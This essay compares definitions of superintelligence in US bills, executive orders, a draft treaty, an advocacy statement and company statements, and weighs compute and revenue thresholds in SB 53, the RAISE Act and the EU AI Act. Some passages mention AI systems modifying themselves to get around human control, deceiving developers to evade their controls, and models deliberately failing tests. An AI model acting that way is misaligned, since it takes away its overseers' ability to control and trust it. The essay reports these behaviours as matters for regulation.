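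The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, renamed its main AI page within a day. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NASA changed the title of Friesen's 2024 explainer to *What is Super Intelligence?* The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but Giella found "AI" in the names of six of the 12 projects listed.

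Not everyone has adopted the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". The new name causes confusion because it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) puts it in *'Super Intelligence'*. A federal report on "SI" may now be about spam filters, which are not what a senator who wants to ban superintelligence has in mind.

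### Calls for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

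This wording requires breadth and a large lead, but it does not specify where the lead comes from. Speed, depth, quality and knowledge count only through their effect on results, and the wording does not mention copies or coordination. "All humans" could mean every individual or all of humanity working together, which are very different standards. These ambiguities don't matter much in a petition, but legislators would have to resolve them in a statute.

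A month earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which does define artificial superintelligence. A system would have to meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it did:

- It can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains.
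- It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The first condition is close to depth, and the third concerns control more than ability. None of the conditions involves speed or numbers. The second sets a surprisingly low bar, since a system only has to equal people in most domains. OpenAI's charter sets a similar bar for AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could therefore be a superintelligence under the bill while its developer still called it an AGI, or did not yet consider it one.

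The bill's main duties, however, apply to all "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they meet this definition. Developers would have to put such systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would mostly use the definition of superintelligence to know what to look out for, and would have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

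In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed an outright ban on superintelligence, along with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill joined dozens of others on AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In early December Sanders was still urging Congress to act.

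To enforce a ban on *developing* superintelligence, regulators would have to stop a project before there was any system to test. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 deals with this by instead banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Senate bill. By common estimates, OpenAI used well over ten times the treaty's limit to train GPT-4 in 2022. The treaty would be much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence itself, but it would stop companies from training many systems that are nowhere near superintelligent.

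### What the companies are aiming for

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". The comparison with a corporation is about total output, so either one very fast system or a million ordinary ones could meet it. The company's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) instead defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have help from AI. This is close to the "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected.

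Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could spend days or weeks on a task. It would work at 10 to 100 times human speed and run as millions of copies, which could act separately or together. In his *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the country has a population of 50 million and takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

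Meta and Microsoft describe what their systems would be for. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them to reach their goals and to "be a better friend". An assistant could do all that without outperforming anybody. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently used the word differently, warning about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Nobody could measure whether a system was "1000x smarter", because intelligence, unlike speed, has no unit.

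In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", a term for AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits, and tends "towards the domain specific". Researchers who use Bostrom's definition would not call a domain-specific system a superintelligence.

| Text | What it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Only the ability to predict, recommend or decide | Every dimension, and any comparison with people |
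| Statement on Superintelligence | Breadth and a large lead over all humans | Where the lead comes from |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Breadth, long independent work, self-modification | Speed, numbers, any lead over people |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Expert skill and total output | Whether the output comes from speed or numbers |
| Amodei | Quality, speed, long tasks, copies that can cooperate | How well the copies must cooperate |
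| Zuckerberg | Usefulness to one person | Every dimension |
| Suleyman | Service to people, limits on autonomy | Every dimension, and breadth |

The companies use the words so differently that a law could not safely rely on their stated aims. A law that did would cover Microsoft, which says it is building a limited kind of superintelligence, but miss Anthropic, whose "powerful AI" is much closer to what the signatories of the Statement fear. Any company could also escape it by renaming its project.

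### Testing Claude Fable 5.2

A regulator deciding whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a superintelligence could quickly apply the executive order's definition. The model makes predictions and recommendations, so it would meet the definition, as would a spam filter.

The answer is also fairly easy under the Statement, because the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. It would get harder as the model caught up, because the regulator would need a list of "essentially all" cognitive tasks and a rule for deciding when a lead is significant.

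The Senate bill is the hardest to apply. Fable 5.2 can work for hours without help, but a lawyer could dispute whether that counts as a "long stretch". The bill does not specify which humans to compare a model with, so whether Fable 5.2 matches human performance in most domains depends on which ones the regulator chooses. Almost any model that can write software could *potentially* modify itself. Two honest regulators could reach opposite conclusions, and a company could contest either one in court for years.

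Parts of Amodei's description are more practical, because a regulator could time the model and count its copies. No test exists for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, but an expert panel, like the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on, could judge it. The panel would need plenty of time and access to the system, and it could begin only once the system existed.

### Compute and revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids these problems by not using the word. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after a late revision. The two laws differ mainly in details such as the deadline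 for reporting a serious incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using the rule of thumb

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the result. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the law would apply.

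The best argument for triggers based on the amount of computation is that a company knows in advance whether it has to comply, and a court can check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long, without anyone having to decide what intelligence is. The number doesn't have to mark the point at which a system becomes dangerous, because it only determines who has to look for danger. SB 53 deals with dangerous behaviour separately. For instance, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

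The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account their benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. This approach suits unusual models better but gives companies less certainty.

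### What the triggers miss

Training compute is at best a rough guide to a model's quality, and it doesn't reflect how a company runs the finished model. Better chips could make the model ten times faster without changing its legal status.

The number of copies matters even more. The model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, falls below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Running it takes about 10¹² operations per token, so a million copies each writing 100 tokens a second would do 10²⁰ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ in less than twelve days, but none of those operations would count toward the threshold unless the company used them for further training. These laws also have no trigger for coordination between models, although Srinivasan and colleagues found that models can behave much worse in a team than alone.

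A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, then in two years developers will need about a ninth as many operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it will cover a growing number of ordinary models.

A company's revenue is a sensible measure of whether it can afford a compliance department, but a poor measure of its AI's ability. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, originally planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan could build one with no revenue. If it crossed the compute threshold in SB 53, it would still have some duties under the law, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

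The federal government has tried measuring ability directly. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security, which set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test or make it fail on purpose. But companies also can't work out for themselves whether their models qualify, so participants may ask in advance.

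Another approach is to monitor how companies use AI to develop new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would give some warning of the feedback that Good predicted, in which machines design better machines, without anyone having to define superintelligence first.

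Regulators could add triggers based on how many copies of a model run at once, how many of them can exchange messages, and how long they work between human reviews. A company that runs its own model could report all three. But unlike training compute, these figures can change within an hour, and a company could keep each group of copies just under the limit. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody would know how many copies were running.
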